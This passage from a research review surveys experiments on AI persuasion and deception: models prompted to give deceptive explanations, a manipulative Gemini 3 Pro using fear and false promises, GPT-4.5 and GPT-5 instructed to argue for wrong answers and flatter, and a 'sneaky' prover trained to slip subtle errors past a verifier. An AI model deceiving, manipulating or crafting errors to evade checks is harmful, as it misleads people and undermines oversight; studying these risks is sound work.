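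Neither experiment shows that deception is generally more persuasive than honesty. In the paid quiz from *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, truthful persuaders succeeded more often than deceptive ones, though that comparison counts people's final answers, not how those answers changed.

### Valid arguments for false conclusions

Danry and colleagues also asked whether people notice when an explanation fails to support its verdict. They called an explanation logically valid if its truth would guarantee the verdict. The deceptive explanation that the Empire State Building has only 44 elevators is false but valid, because a building with only 44 elevators cannot have more than 70. The bus tour explanation is invalid, because Planned Parenthood could run the tour without announcing an "Abort-a-Palooza".

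Invalidity weakened deception by 0.35 points (standard error 0.14) on false headlines and by 0.13 points (0.19) on false trivia. The trivia estimate is indistinguishable from zero, but again the two subjects do not differ clearly (z of about 0.9).

In the 2025 paper, deceptive explanations raised belief in false headlines by 0.92 points when they were valid and by 0.57 points when they were invalid. The paper's discussion treats invalid explanations as having no effect on false headlines, which these coefficients contradict.

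There are two reasons to doubt even the smaller claim. First, no headline had both a valid and an invalid deceptive explanation, so the comparison is between different headlines. Of the 11 false ones, 4 had valid deceptive explanations and 7 had invalid ones. The 7 included the hanging of Dick Cheney and a Nobel Peace Prize for Anthony Fauci, the US government scientist who became well known during the COVID-19 pandemic. People may have resisted these because the headlines were hard to believe rather than because the arguments were bad. Second, according to the text, the analysis covers only people who saw explanations, but the table lists all 11,780 headline ratings, including those from people who saw only a label and had no argument to judge.

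A later experiment, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), gives the idea some independent support. When 308 people answered objective questions with the help of a language model, they relied less on its wrong answers if the explanations contained inconsistencies or the model provided sources. An inconsistency is easier to notice than a missing logical link because the reader only has to compare two statements in the same text.

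The quality of the argument also seems to have mattered on trivia. In the 2024 version of their paper, Danry and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4, to estimate on a scale from 0 to 1 how strongly the public would think each explanation supported its verdict. Deceptive explanations with higher scores were more persuasive, by an estimated 0.73 points across the whole range for false trivia and 1.26 for false headlines. How true the premises were likely to seem had no clear effect for either subject. This analysis was exploratory and based on a model's guesses about human readers, but it suggests that people did not simply ignore explanations of trivia.

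### Knowledge, trust and reflection

If prior knowledge protects people from deception, those who know more about a topic should resist it better. Participants rated their knowledge of each topic from 1 to 5, and the relation between these ratings and belief differed between trivia and news headlines.

When a false headline had a wrong label with no explanation, people believed it 0.16 points less for each additional standard deviation of self-rated knowledge. With a deceptive explanation, this difference shrank to 0.05 points. For false trivia, it grew from 0.05 points with a wrong label to 0.15 with a deceptive explanation. This contrast between headlines and trivia (z of about 2.7) is statistically clearer than the difference between them in what explanations added overall.

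Trivia explanations plausibly give knowledgeable readers something specific to reject. For the false claim that K is worth four points in Scrabble, GPT-3 generated the explanation that every consonant except B is worth four. Scrabble players know this is wrong, and a label without an explanation would have given them less to object to. A political explanation may instead remind readers of real events that make the headline seem more likely.

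But the evidence for this interpretation is weak. The researchers tested several personal traits, and some contrasts will look large by chance. The 2024 version also gives the trivia coefficient one sign in its text and the opposite sign in its table. The contrast disappears if the text is right, though the table is probably correct, since the later paper repeats it. Finally, people rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback. A convincing false explanation could have made them feel better informed, so higher self-rated knowledge could be a result of the deception rather than a cause of it.

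People who consider themselves knowledgeable had a small advantage over others with bare labels, but lost most of it with deceptive explanations. They did not end up more credulous than everyone else. The 2025 paper describes them as more likely to believe false headlines after a deceptive explanation, which is a stronger claim than the coefficients support.

Trust in AI had a similar effect on both subjects. For each standard deviation of trust, a wrong label raised belief in false statements by an extra 0.35 points on headlines and 0.38 on trivia, and explanations did not increase this further. Scores on a short test of cognitive reflection, the tendency to question one's first intuitive answer, were not clearly related to the effect of deception on either subject. Reflection could help with Trouche and colleagues' puzzles because a careful reader could work out the answer, but it can't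 supply a missing fact, such as the number of elevators in the Empire State Building.

### Why a bare label might be enough for trivia

The difference in what explanations add, if it is real, may come from what is at stake, as Danry and colleagues suggest. People care about news, which often touches their politics, so they want reasons before they change their minds. Few people mind being wrong about trivia such as Bugatti cars, so a label is enough. This explanation is plausible but untested. If it is right, paying people for correct trivia answers would make them more demanding, so bare labels would lose some of their effect and explanations would add more.

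Another reason is demonstrability, or how easily an answer can be shown to be correct. A reader who doesn't know whether the Empire State Building has more than 70 elevators also doesn't know whether it has 44, so the explanation adds detail but no evidence. If this is right, honest explanations of trivia should also add little. In the experiment, they improved ratings by 0.02 points on false trivia and 0.09 on true trivia, compared with a correct label.

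However, honest explanations also added little on headlines (0.07 and 0.15 points). For the false headlines, this may be because most readers needed no help to reject them. *Reducing Misinformation Credibility* (Mena, 2025) found that explanations may make warning labels on social media more effective when the misinformation is credible to begin with, but few of the false headlines in Danry and colleagues' set were credible.

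The implausibility of the headlines might also explain why deceptive explanations made more difference for headlines than for trivia. A one-word verdict may be enough to persuade someone who is unsure whether Monaco is the smallest country in the world. Most people would want some supporting detail before believing that Vladimir Putin bombed a villa owned by Joe Biden in Ukraine, and GPT-3's explanation mentioned a highway, a village and a newspaper report. If plausibility explains the difference, implausible trivia would show the same pattern as implausible news. Testing this would require headlines and trivia that people find equally believable before they get any advice.

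The near-zero average for trivia could also come from effects in opposite directions cancelling out. Some of GPT-3's explanations were plausible, but others contained errors that would have made readers doubt a label they had been ready to accept, such as the claim that the moon is 2,159,000 kilometers wide (it is about 3,500) or that Meryl Streep has never won an Academy Award. Even the honest explanations contained mistakes, including one that placed the femur, the thigh bone, at the lower end of the leg. A modern model makes far fewer such mistakes, so its deceptive explanations might add to the label's effect where GPT-3's did not.

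Evidence from other experiments favors this last possibility. Kim and colleagues also used questions with objective answers, and found that explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, people also accepted more of an AI's answers as correct when they saw its reasoning or an explanation. False trust was especially high when the explanation argued only for the answer, as deceptive explanations are designed to do, and lowest when it gave points on both sides. If these results carry over to quiz questions, the finding that labels are enough for trivia may apply only to explanations as poor as GPT-3's.

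## Health and science claims

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a much newer model than GPT-3, on health, personal finance and public policy. Their nine experiments included 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. The model had its largest effect in finance and its smallest in health. However, health may rank low because of the comparison the researchers chose, and the share of people who accept inaccurate medical answers ranges from 11% to 87% across experiments.

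### Supplements, funds and policies

In the health experiments, participants picked a problem (sleep, digestion or inflammation) and compared two fictional supplements. One worked faster or better but carried more risk. For example, one sleep tablet put 90% of users to sleep within 20 minutes but left 30% groggy the next morning, while the other took 60 to 90 minutes and had few side effects. In the finance experiments, participants divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between a steady fund and a risky one. In the policy experiments, they rated a real proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition.

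Participants gave a rating from 0 to 100 before and after receiving one-sided information. About a third read six cards that favored one side. The rest exchanged at least five messages with the model, which had a hidden goal of promoting one option. Half of this group talked to a manipulative version, which the researchers had told to use tactics such as appeals to fear and false promises. The other half talked to a restricted version, which had the same goal but was told not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

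So the experiments test manipulation in general, which is broader than deceptive explanation. A model that told no lies and merely chose its facts carefully would count as successful. There is also no answer key, since neither supplement is the right choice, and accuracy loss has no meaning here. Akbulut and colleagues use two other measures. Among people who began on the opposite side from the cards or the model, they count those who crossed the midpoint of the scale. Among the rest, they count those who moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for instance from 60 to 80. Their published counts give these percentages:

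| | Health | Public policy | Finance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changed sides: cards | 46% | 31% | 35% |
| Changed sides: restricted model | 41% | 46% | 62% |
| Changed sides: manipulative model | 55% | 49% | 65% |
| Strengthened view: cards | 58% | 47% | 17% |
| Strengthened view: restricted model | 50% | 55% | 42% |
| Strengthened view: manipulative model | 59% | 56% | 49% |

The manipulative model got more people to switch sides than the cards did, by 30 percentage points in finance, 18 in policy and 9 in health. The restricted model's lead over the cards was 27 points in finance and 14 in policy. In health, it changed no more minds and strengthened fewer preferences than the cards did.

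Afterwards, the researchers gave people ways to act on their choice. In policy, 40% signed a petition after talking to the manipulative model, 39% after the restricted one and 34% after the cards. In finance, the corresponding figures for staking a bonus on their chosen investment were 62%, 60% and 52%. The groups were similar on both health measures: about 21% of each wanted to consult a health adviser, and about 10% gave up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. Donations to a campaign group and requests for financial advice did not clearly differ either. The action offered always matched the person's final choice, whatever the model had argued for, so these figures measure commitment more than persuasion.

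Manipulative tactics seem to have done little to make the model more persuasive on policy, the only subject in which the researchers counted them. The tactics appeared in 30% of the manipulative model's replies and 9% of the restricted model's, but the two versions changed the minds of almost the same share of people. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's views.

The Indian sample differed from the British or American one in 22 of 24 comparisons. On health and policy, Indian participants were more likely to act on their choice, by seeking advice, signing or paying, although fewer of them had strengthened their views. Americans were more likely than British participants to strengthen their views on policy and to donate. In health and finance, the American and British samples differed only in how many people committed money. All these comparisons pool people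 who talked to the model with people who read the cards, so they measure how readily people in each country changed their minds or spent their bonuses. The model could still have been equally persuasive, relative to the cards, in all three countries.

### Were the health cards unusually persuasive?

Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model may look weak in health because the health cards were persuasive. Those cards imitated reviews by people who had tried the supplement ("Worked in 2 hours!"), whereas the finance cards gave analysts' opinions and the policy cards listed arguments. The health cards did change more minds than the others, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

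If strong cards explain the ranking, it should change when we look only at people who talked to the model. For changes of side, it partly does. The manipulative model did slightly better in health than in policy (55% against 49%) and the restricted model did slightly worse (41% against 46%), but both gaps could be due to chance. Without the cards, it is therefore hard to rank health against policy, while finance stays ahead of both.

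The order reverses for strengthened views, with the manipulative model strengthening 59% in health, 56% in policy and 49% in finance. Its advantage over the cards is largest in finance because the finance cards strengthened only 17% of views. People may be reluctant to put nearly all their money into one fund, whoever recommends it.

Comparing the model's rates alone would also be unfair, because most people probably held firmer views about facial recognition than about two supplements they had just heard of, and a weak preference is easier to flip. The experiments did not include a group that received no information, so it is unclear how many ratings would have crossed the midpoint anyway.

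The cards also can't explain the difference between the manipulative and restricted models within health. The share of participants who changed their minds was 14 points higher with the manipulative model, compared with about 3 points higher in each of the other subjects. On a five-point scale, participants rated the restricted health model's knowledge at 2.8 and the manipulative one's at 3.3, while every version in finance and policy scored above 4. They also found the health model more repetitive. The researchers suspect that its safety training on health topics made it stick closely to its instructions.

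Another reason may be that the researchers invented the health products. There are no facts about a supplement that doesn't exist, so a model that isn't allowed to make things up can add little to the description people have already read. The researchers invented the funds too, but a model can still make many true claims about stock markets. If this is right, the low health figures would not carry over to real drugs, because a model can make many claims about them, both true and false.

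### Factual claims with and without sources

Claims that are true or false allow a more direct measure. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave 80 people 20 claims each, such as the true claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons and that only one spacecraft has visited it. The claims covered general facts, did not focus on health, and came from a collection whose contributors had tried to fool readers. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, read ten passages from Wikipedia and then explained whether each claim was true. It judged 78% of the claims correctly. Nobody had told it to lie, so its wrong explanations were accidental.

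Each of five groups had 16 people and received a different kind of help. The table shows how often they judged the claims correctly.

| Help | Claims GPT-3.5 got right | Claims GPT-3.5 got wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61% | 49% |
| GPT-3.5's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Wrong explanations lowered people's accuracy by 14 points, and right ones raised it by 26. The loss is close to the 15 points that Liu and colleagues measured with a deliberately deceptive model. But because the groups were small, its standard error is about 8 points, so the true loss could be near zero or near 30.

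The passages made the task at least partly checkable, since they contained all the necessary evidence for 81.5% of the claims. People who had only the passages were 19 points more accurate than people who had only a wrong explanation, but checking took two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute for reading an explanation.

When the explanation was wrong, people with both the passages and the explanation were 11 points less accurate than people with the passages alone, even though they had the same evidence and spent at least as long on each claim. That gap could be chance, but it suggests that a source may protect people less when it is shown with a confident wrong answer.

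When people saw only a wrong explanation and still judged the claim correctly, 41% of the reasons they gave were that the explanation contradicted itself. In one case, GPT-3.5 labeled as false the claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but its explanation gave his place of death as Osterville, Massachusetts, and his burial place as the Bronx. A current model would probably contradict itself less often.

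People who followed wrong explanations often wrote that they knew nothing about the topic and so trusted ChatGPT. Having misleading intuitions about a topic can be worse than knowing nothing about it. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of their pilot participants could answer. When the model gave no explanation or source, people agreed with 78% of its wrong answers and only 67% of its right ones. The researchers attributed this to choosing questions whose wrong answers seemed more plausible than the right ones.

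### Inaccurate medical answers

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 answer 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, a website where doctors reply. NEJM AI published the work in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. Four physicians rated 56% of GPT-3's answers as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy.

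In one experiment, 96 lay people each read ten answers without knowing who had written them. They called 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy AI answers and 81% of the doctors' answers. Their willingness to follow the advice was similar for all three groups, at 4.0, 3.9 and 3.7 on a five-point scale. In a separate experiment, people who tried to tell the doctors' answers from GPT-3's were right about half the time.

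The 87% is close to a false positive rate, but some of these answers were doubtful rather than wrong, because an answer counted as low-accuracy if most of the physicians' verdicts were "maybe" or worse. The errors can be mild. When one patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin, the doctor's answer was no, and GPT-3's answer was that it might help but nothing was guaranteed.

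The doctors' answers were also a weak standard, because they were quick forum posts with typing errors and readers found them harder to understand than GPT-3's. Nobody recorded what the participants believed beforehand, so the experiment shows how much bad advice people accept but not how many beliefs the advice changed.

These results are outdated as a measure of medical accuracy, but Shekar and colleagues expect people to keep accepting errors from newer models. This is plausible because better writing does not make mistakes easier for a lay reader to spot.

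### Answers written to be wrong

Few experimenters give people deliberately false health advice, because someone might act on it. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) used a misleading article about trickle-down economics partly to avoid this danger. Correcting the falsehoods afterwards may make such experiments easier to defend, since Costello and colleagues found that a later correction reversed the effect of an AI's arguments for a conspiracy theory. Still, the two recent health experiments with intentional falsehoods used mild ones, and neither measured what people believed before reading.

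In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 99 Polish students to read one of three conversations written by GPT-4. In each, an AI assistant recommends exercise for mental health. One conversation was accurate. Another contained moderate pseudoscience, such as the claims that exercise "detoxifies the brain" and can replace psychotherapy for clinical depression. In the third, the assistant claimed that electromagnetic fields from contracting muscles realign nerve pathways.

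On a seven-point scale, the students rated the accurate conversation's credibility at 5.3, the moderate pseudoscience at 3.7 and the extreme version at 3.4. They found the accurate one clearly more credible, but the difference between the two false ones could be due to chance. They were about as willing to share false conversations as accurate ones.

The students still rated the false conversations near the middle of the scale, perhaps because the main advice was sound. Exercise does help with mental health, so they were mostly judging bad reasons for a correct conclusion. Deceptive explanations usually support a wrong conclusion, which is harder to make convincing.

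*But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) tested how 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, judged 15 short chatbot answers about five health complaints. An AI system had written ten of the answers to be accurate and five to be inaccurate. The share of people who thought a wrong answer was accurate ranged from 11% for heartburn to 36% for a headache with visual disturbance. Between 62% and 87% correctly judged the right answers to be accurate. The chatbot's tone made little difference, since people generally thought it sounded confident even when its wording was tentative.

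Everyone saw the answers in the same order, and each wrong answer came after a right one about the same complaint. This made the wrong answers easier to catch, because people could compare the two. The researchers decided which answers were accurate themselves, and no clinician checked them.

Set beside the accidental errors, the deliberate ones fooled far fewer people:

| Experiment | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
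| --- | --- | --- |
| Shekar and colleagues: GPT-3's accidental errors about medicine | 95% | 87% |
| Si and colleagues: GPT-3.5's accidental errors about general facts | 87% | 65% |
| Denecke and Gabarron: medical answers written to be wrong | 75% | 23% |

The two medical experiments differ most in their results, so the subject can't account for these differences. Some of the gap comes from the scales, because Denecke and Gabarron let people give a neutral answer, and people did so for 19% of the wrong advice. The kind of error probably matters more. A model's accidental mistakes usually resemble right answers, but a model asked simply for an inaccurate answer may give an obviously wrong one. Someone who wanted to mislead patients would ask for plausible errors, and experimenters have good reasons not to try that on the public.

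### Knowledge and caution

Nobody had prior knowledge of the invented supplements, so better knowledge can't explain why Gemini 3 Pro did worst in health. And 46% of people changed sides after reading six anonymous comments, so general caution about health doesn't fit well either. People may have been wary of taking health advice from an AI in particular. Their low ratings of the model would fit that, but they rated it after the conversation and could have just found the conversation dull.

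Other experiments suggest that distrust of AI does little to protect people from a particular false text. Spearing and colleagues found that their article influenced readers' reasoning whether the researchers attributed it to ChatGPT or to a human. A passage on why AI systems make errors reduced trust in AI in general but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. Shekar and colleagues told people that the medical answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor with AI assistance. People trusted GPT-3's accurate answers more when they thought a doctor had written them, but the label did not detectably change their trust in the inaccurate ones.

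Knowledge may matter more for real complaints. Heartburn is common and many people know how to treat it, which could be why so few accepted the wrong advice about it. But each complaint had only one wrong answer, so the wording of that answer could explain the difference just as well. Denecke and Gabarron found no link between trust and how well people thought they understood health information. However, they tested trust across right and wrong answers together, so someone who trusted the right answers more and the wrong ones less would look average.

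Knowing the limits of one's knowledge could also help. In the exercise experiment, students who were more willing to admit that their views on health might be wrong gave the two false conversations lower ratings (correlations of −0.39 and −0.46). The correlation was close to zero for the accurate conversation (−0.04), and Rządeczka and colleagues conclude that humility helps people filter out falsehoods selectively. With 33 students per conversation, the differences between these correlations could be due to chance.

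People's existing beliefs also limit how far an honest AI can move them. In *Human–Generative AI Interactions and Their Effects on Beliefs About Health Issues*, students had ordinary conversations with ChatGPT about flu vaccination and climate change. Their average score for misconceptions about the vaccine fell from 2.93 to 2.43. Their score for climate misconceptions stayed at 2.20, a lower starting point that left less room for improvement.

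People are most cautious about health claims when deciding whether to act on them. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, reviews experiments with false health claims, such as social media posts about COVID-19 vaccines, and concludes that their average effect on people's intentions is small. Similarly, in the supplement experiments, the manipulative model changed the preferences of more than half of the people who had disagreed with it, but people who talked to it were about as likely to pay for a trial as those who read the cards.

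## Physics, probability, logic and mathematics problems

In short chats about reasoning puzzles, AI persuaders often talked people out of right answers they had felt almost certain of. This happened even though people can test many claims in physics, logic and mathematics just by thinking, which should limit the damage from deceptive explanations. People do better when they look for mistakes in a written solution, but they still accept about one wrong solution in five, even in school mathematics.

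### Thirty puzzles

Jones and colleagues put together 30 questions that people find hard and like to argue about, each with two possible answers. Fifteen were about physics, six about probability, five about general facts and four about logic. When 90 undergraduates tried them alone, they got 47% right, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

The hardest question was about a canoe floating in a swimming pool. Someone takes a rock out of the canoe and puts it in the water. Does the water level go up or down? Only 19% correctly answered that it goes down. In the canoe, the rock pushes aside its own weight in water. On the bottom of the pool, it pushes aside only its own volume, which is less water because rock is denser.

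Participants answered all 30 questions, rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%, and then discussed five of the questions with an adviser. In the first three experiments, the participants were undergraduates and the adviser was an AI model, GPT-4.5. In the fourth, the participants were adults recruited online, and the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant. The researchers assigned the adviser an answer to argue for, and GPT-4.5's instructions allowed it to lie.

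Participants' first four discussions were about questions they had felt especially sure of, half of which they had answered correctly. In the first two experiments, the fifth discussion was about a question they had felt very unsure of. The first and last discussions are the most useful for comparing true and false arguments. In the first, participants knew nothing yet about the adviser's reliability. In the last, except in the third experiment, whether the adviser argued for the truth was random.

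The table shows how often the AI won people over when it disagreed with them.

| Discussion | Average confidence beforehand | AI argued for the right answer | AI argued for the wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First, experiments 1 and 2 | About 90% | 84% | 57% |
| Last, experiment 1 | 21% | 76% | 82% |
| Last, experiment 4 (GPT-5) | 90% | 78% | 63% |

When people felt sure of their answers, the AI did 27 points better with right answers than with wrong ones in the first two experiments. The 15-point advantage in the fourth experiment could be due to chance. When people felt unsure, the AI did at least as well with wrong answers as with right ones, and there was also no clear difference on such questions in the second experiment.

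In the fourth experiment, human persuaders succeeded in the last discussion 65% of the time with right answers and 33% with wrong ones. Their success rate was only 26% when they had to argue for a wrong answer that they had rejected themselves. GPT-5 succeeded with wrong answers about twice as often as people did, but the experiment was too small to show that the gap between right and wrong answers was smaller for GPT-5 than for people.

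### Confidence helps people who are right

Whenever the AI disagreed with someone who was right, it was arguing for a wrong answer, because each question had only two. The truth advantage therefore compares how easily an AI corrects people who are wrong with how easily it misleads people who are right. Jones and colleagues estimated both from 677 AI conversations across the four experiments:

| Confidence beforehand | AI corrects a wrong answer | AI overturns a right answer | Truth advantage |
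| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 83% | 82% | 1 point |
| 90% | 77% | 60% | 17 points |

Almost all of the truth advantage comes from people who were confidently right. Confidence made little difference to people who were wrong, but it should have protected their answers too if it just made people stubborn. A more plausible explanation is that many of the confidently right people had a good reason for their answer and could compare it with what the AI told them.

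People can't tell which group they are in. Participants were wrong in 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence. This share would be lower for ordinary questions, because these were chosen to be misleading. But someone who feels sure about a puzzle like these has little reason to trust that feeling.

The advantage could also come from the persuader. An AI might argue better for the answer it would have given anyway, which is usually the right one. GPT-4.5 also sometimes gave up arguing for wrong answers. Leaving out those conversations made the overall truth advantage small enough that it could be due to chance, but made its link with confidence slightly stronger. The first explanation seems less likely for human persuaders, who were about as successful at arguing for the right answer when they had initially gotten the question wrong (57%) as when they had gotten it right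 (55%).

The AI overturned an estimated 60% of right answers even when participants were 90% confident in them. In the third experiment, the last question was always one that the participant had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and the AI still overturned 42% of these answers. The corresponding loss in Liu and colleagues' paid trivia quiz was about 22%. The comparison is rough, since Jones and colleagues did not pay for correct answers and had no group without advice, but it gives no sign that people are less easily misled on reasoning problems than on trivia.

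By contrast, everyone who had understood Trouche and colleagues' marriage puzzle kept the right answer. But they read only one argument, while GPT-4.5 could respond to objections. Also, on a question with two options, someone can be right and confident without understanding why the answer is right.

### Reasons help the truth more than the lie

In the third experiment, some participants got a bare label instead of a conversation. Among people who received no feedback, the AI succeeded this often on the first four questions when it disagreed with them:

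| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bare label | 25% | 32% |
| Conversation | 81% | 48% |

When the AI gave only a label, correct labels had no advantage over incorrect ones. Conversation added 56 points when the AI argued for the right answer and 16 when it argued for the wrong one. We would expect this difference for problems whose correct answers can be demonstrated. In Danry and colleagues' trivia experiment, by contrast, honest explanations added almost nothing to a correct label. However, GPT-3 wrote those explanations, and participants could not ask it questions.

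Each AI in this comparison argued for either four right answers or four wrong ones, so its earlier arguments could have affected its later success. This probably explains little of the gap, because without feedback the AI's record made no clear difference on the fifth question. A bigger problem is that the gap was only 6 percentage points in the first conversation (65% success for right answers against 59% for wrong ones), which could be chance. The gap grew over the next three conversations, and it is unclear why.

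Jones and colleagues also used a language model to label the tactics in every conversation. The AI used calculations or mathematical reasoning more often when its answer was right, but these tactics had no clear link to success in persuading people. This is weak evidence against the idea that technical arguments persuade people because they look rigorous, partly because GPT-4.5 had to write casually and use at most 300 characters per message in the first experiment, which rules out a long derivation.

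Flattery had the clearest link to success. When the AI's first message complimented the participant's intelligence or reasoning, the odds of success were about 2.5 times as high, even after allowing for what the participant had written first. The AI may still have flattered people who already seemed ready to agree, so this doesn't show that flattery caused the success.

### When the persuader gives up

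One puzzle was much harder to lie about than the others. A sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10. On what day is the jar half full? The answer is day 9, because the starter doubles once more to fill the jar. The tempting but wrong answer is day 5, half of 10.

Working backwards from the full jar gives:

- day 9: 1/2
- day 8: 1/4
- day 7: 1/8
- day 6: 1/16
- day 5: 1/32

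Suppose a starter doubles every day and fills its jar on day 10. If the jar were half full on day 5, it would be full on day 6, and by day 10 there would be enough starter for 16 jars. An AI arguing for day 5 therefore can't give a consistent answer when someone asks about day 6. Saying the jar is full by then contradicts the statement that it fills on day 10, and saying it isn't full contradicts the daily doubling.

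GPT-4.5 gave up in 54% of the conversations in which it had to argue for day 5. This puzzle accounted for 48% of all the times an AI gave up in the four experiments, while on 11 of the 30 questions no AI ever gave up. The contrast fits the coherence account. By comparison, an AI can deny that all the planets would fit between the Earth and the moon just by misstating a few diameters, which most people don't know.

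When the AI disagreed with someone, it persuaded them 71% of the time if it held firm, but only 8% of the time if it conceded. The AI models conceded in 8% of the conversations in which they deliberately argued for a wrong answer, but in only 1 of the 1,467 in which they argued for a right one.

Resistance seems to have made models arguing for a wrong answer more likely to concede. They conceded 11% of the time to people who had started out disagreeing and 2.6% of the time to people who had started out agreeing. But resistance wasn't always necessary, since about a fifth of concessions came in the AI's first message, and in 14 of 119 cases the AI corrected someone who had already accepted the wrong answer.

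This protection may be disappearing, since GPT-5 did not concede in any of its 702 conversations in the fourth experiment. The researchers had removed the sourdough puzzle and five others, but on the remaining questions, GPT-4.5 had conceded in 4.6% of the conversations in which it argued for a wrong answer. GPT-5 was apparently better at following the instruction never to change its position. Because the experiment omitted the sourdough puzzle, we don't know whether people would have noticed the contradiction themselves if the AI had kept insisting that the answer was day 5.

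### Too few logic questions to compare subjects

We can't tell from these experiments whether people are easier to deceive about physics than about logic. Jones and colleagues plot the AI's success on each question but do not report rates by category. Anyone could calculate these from the public data, but the rate for logic would depend on only four questions. In the third experiment, the last question was a logic question for 83 of the 420 participants, and 47 of those 83 received the sourdough puzzle.

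The choice of questions also depended on each person's answers and confidence, so the people who discussed one puzzle differed from those who discussed another. The categories also don't group questions by how easily people can check the answers. A participant could work out from the weight of the displaced water that melting ice won't make a full bathtub overflow, but it's hard to settle another of the physics questions, whether sinks generally drain in opposite directions in the two hemispheres, without looking it up.

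Most questions showed a truth advantage, but its size varied widely and for a few questions it was reversed. One exception was whether the repeating decimal 0.999... equals 1. It does, and the usual proof is short:

1. Let x = 0.999...
2. Then 10x = 9.999...
3. Subtract the first line from the second: 9x = 9.
4. So x = 1.

The AI nevertheless had more success arguing that the two numbers are different. People can easily believe that 0.999... always falls slightly short of 1, and someone who believes this may suspect a trick in step 3 and reject the proof.

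### Solutions written to mislead

Readers can go through a written solution line by line, which should make it easier to check than a claim in a chat. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to exploit readers who check badly. They used school word problems and two language models from OpenAI. The larger model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scored how likely each was to be correct.

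The training went through several rounds, each with two stages. First, the verifier learned to give correct solutions higher scores than wrong ones. Then the prover practiced two roles. In the helpful role its task was to write convincing correct solutions, and in the sneaky role convincing wrong ones. If V is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for that batch, the prover's reward was:

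- V, if V is positive and the solution fits the role
- −V, if V is positive and the solution doesn't fit the role
- −1, if V is zero or negative

In the sneaky role, the prover therefore received the highest reward for wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. The verifier trained on those solutions in the next round, so the prover had to make its errors subtler.

Early sneaky solutions were often absurd. One, for a problem about selling lemonade, began by discussing the meaning of the word "lemonade". A later example shows how much they improved. In the problem, Tom and Jerry want to paint three rooms of 600, 300 and 250 square feet and split the cost equally. A gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and costs $50. The rooms add up to 1,150 square feet, and 1,150 ÷ 400 is 2.875, so they need three gallons and pay $75 each. The sneaky solution miscalculates the division as 3.25, correctly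 rounds that up to four gallons, and concludes that they pay $100 each.

Only the division is wrong. A reader can catch the error by working out that three gallons cover 1,200 square feet, but someone who only follows the argument may not check this.

The evidence about human readers is thin. In a pilot study, ten contractors had one minute to judge each sneaky solution. They labeled a fairly high share correctly, but the share fell as the prover's training progressed. They saw the rounds in order over about a month, so fatigue could explain some of the decline. If they got better with practice, however, the true decline was larger. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed, but they report the decline in their abstract without this warning.

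Their main study was much larger, with 75 contractors and almost 16,000 judgments, but it included no sneaky solutions. The contractors had 45 seconds per solution and no scratch paper or calculator, and were told they might not have time to read everything.

The main study shows that errors can become harder to catch even when nobody is trying to hide them. The researchers trained another model only for correctness. As its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, contractors judged them more slowly and less accurately. The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge over the rounds, but it solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness.

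### How many errors people catch

Three later studies measured how well people find errors in AI-written mathematics. The first, *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026), had 195 American adults solve three school problems and grade solutions to nine others. Participants earned a 10-cent bonus for each correct response. The typical person took 38 minutes in all, about three minutes per problem, and grading took less time than solving.

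People solved 80.8% of the problems correctly. They recognized 83.1% of the correct solutions and identified 80.3% of those with a wrong answer, so their false positive rate was about 20%. The researchers told an AI model to write the wrong solutions, but it wasn't trained to make them convincing.

Participants also graded solutions with the right answer but flawed reasoning, and caught 74.5% of them. Some had steps in the wrong order. Others were circular, such as one that used a made-up "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" to explain why a boy with 60 toy vehicles must have 20 trucks. When the flaw was a missing step, participants did little better than chance. A missing step does no harm if the answer is right, but a deceptive explanation could leave out the step that contains the error.

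The second study, *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), tested whether a better layout would help. Each of 125 university students received ten solutions to school problems, with no time limit. Nine of the ten contained a planted error, such as a wrong calculation or a confused unit. One group read the reasoning as plain text, while the others saw it in an interactive form, as highlighted steps, simple computer code or a diagram.

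| Layout | Judged correctly | Found the wrong step | Seconds per solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 65 |
| Highlighted steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 60 |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60 |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 58 |

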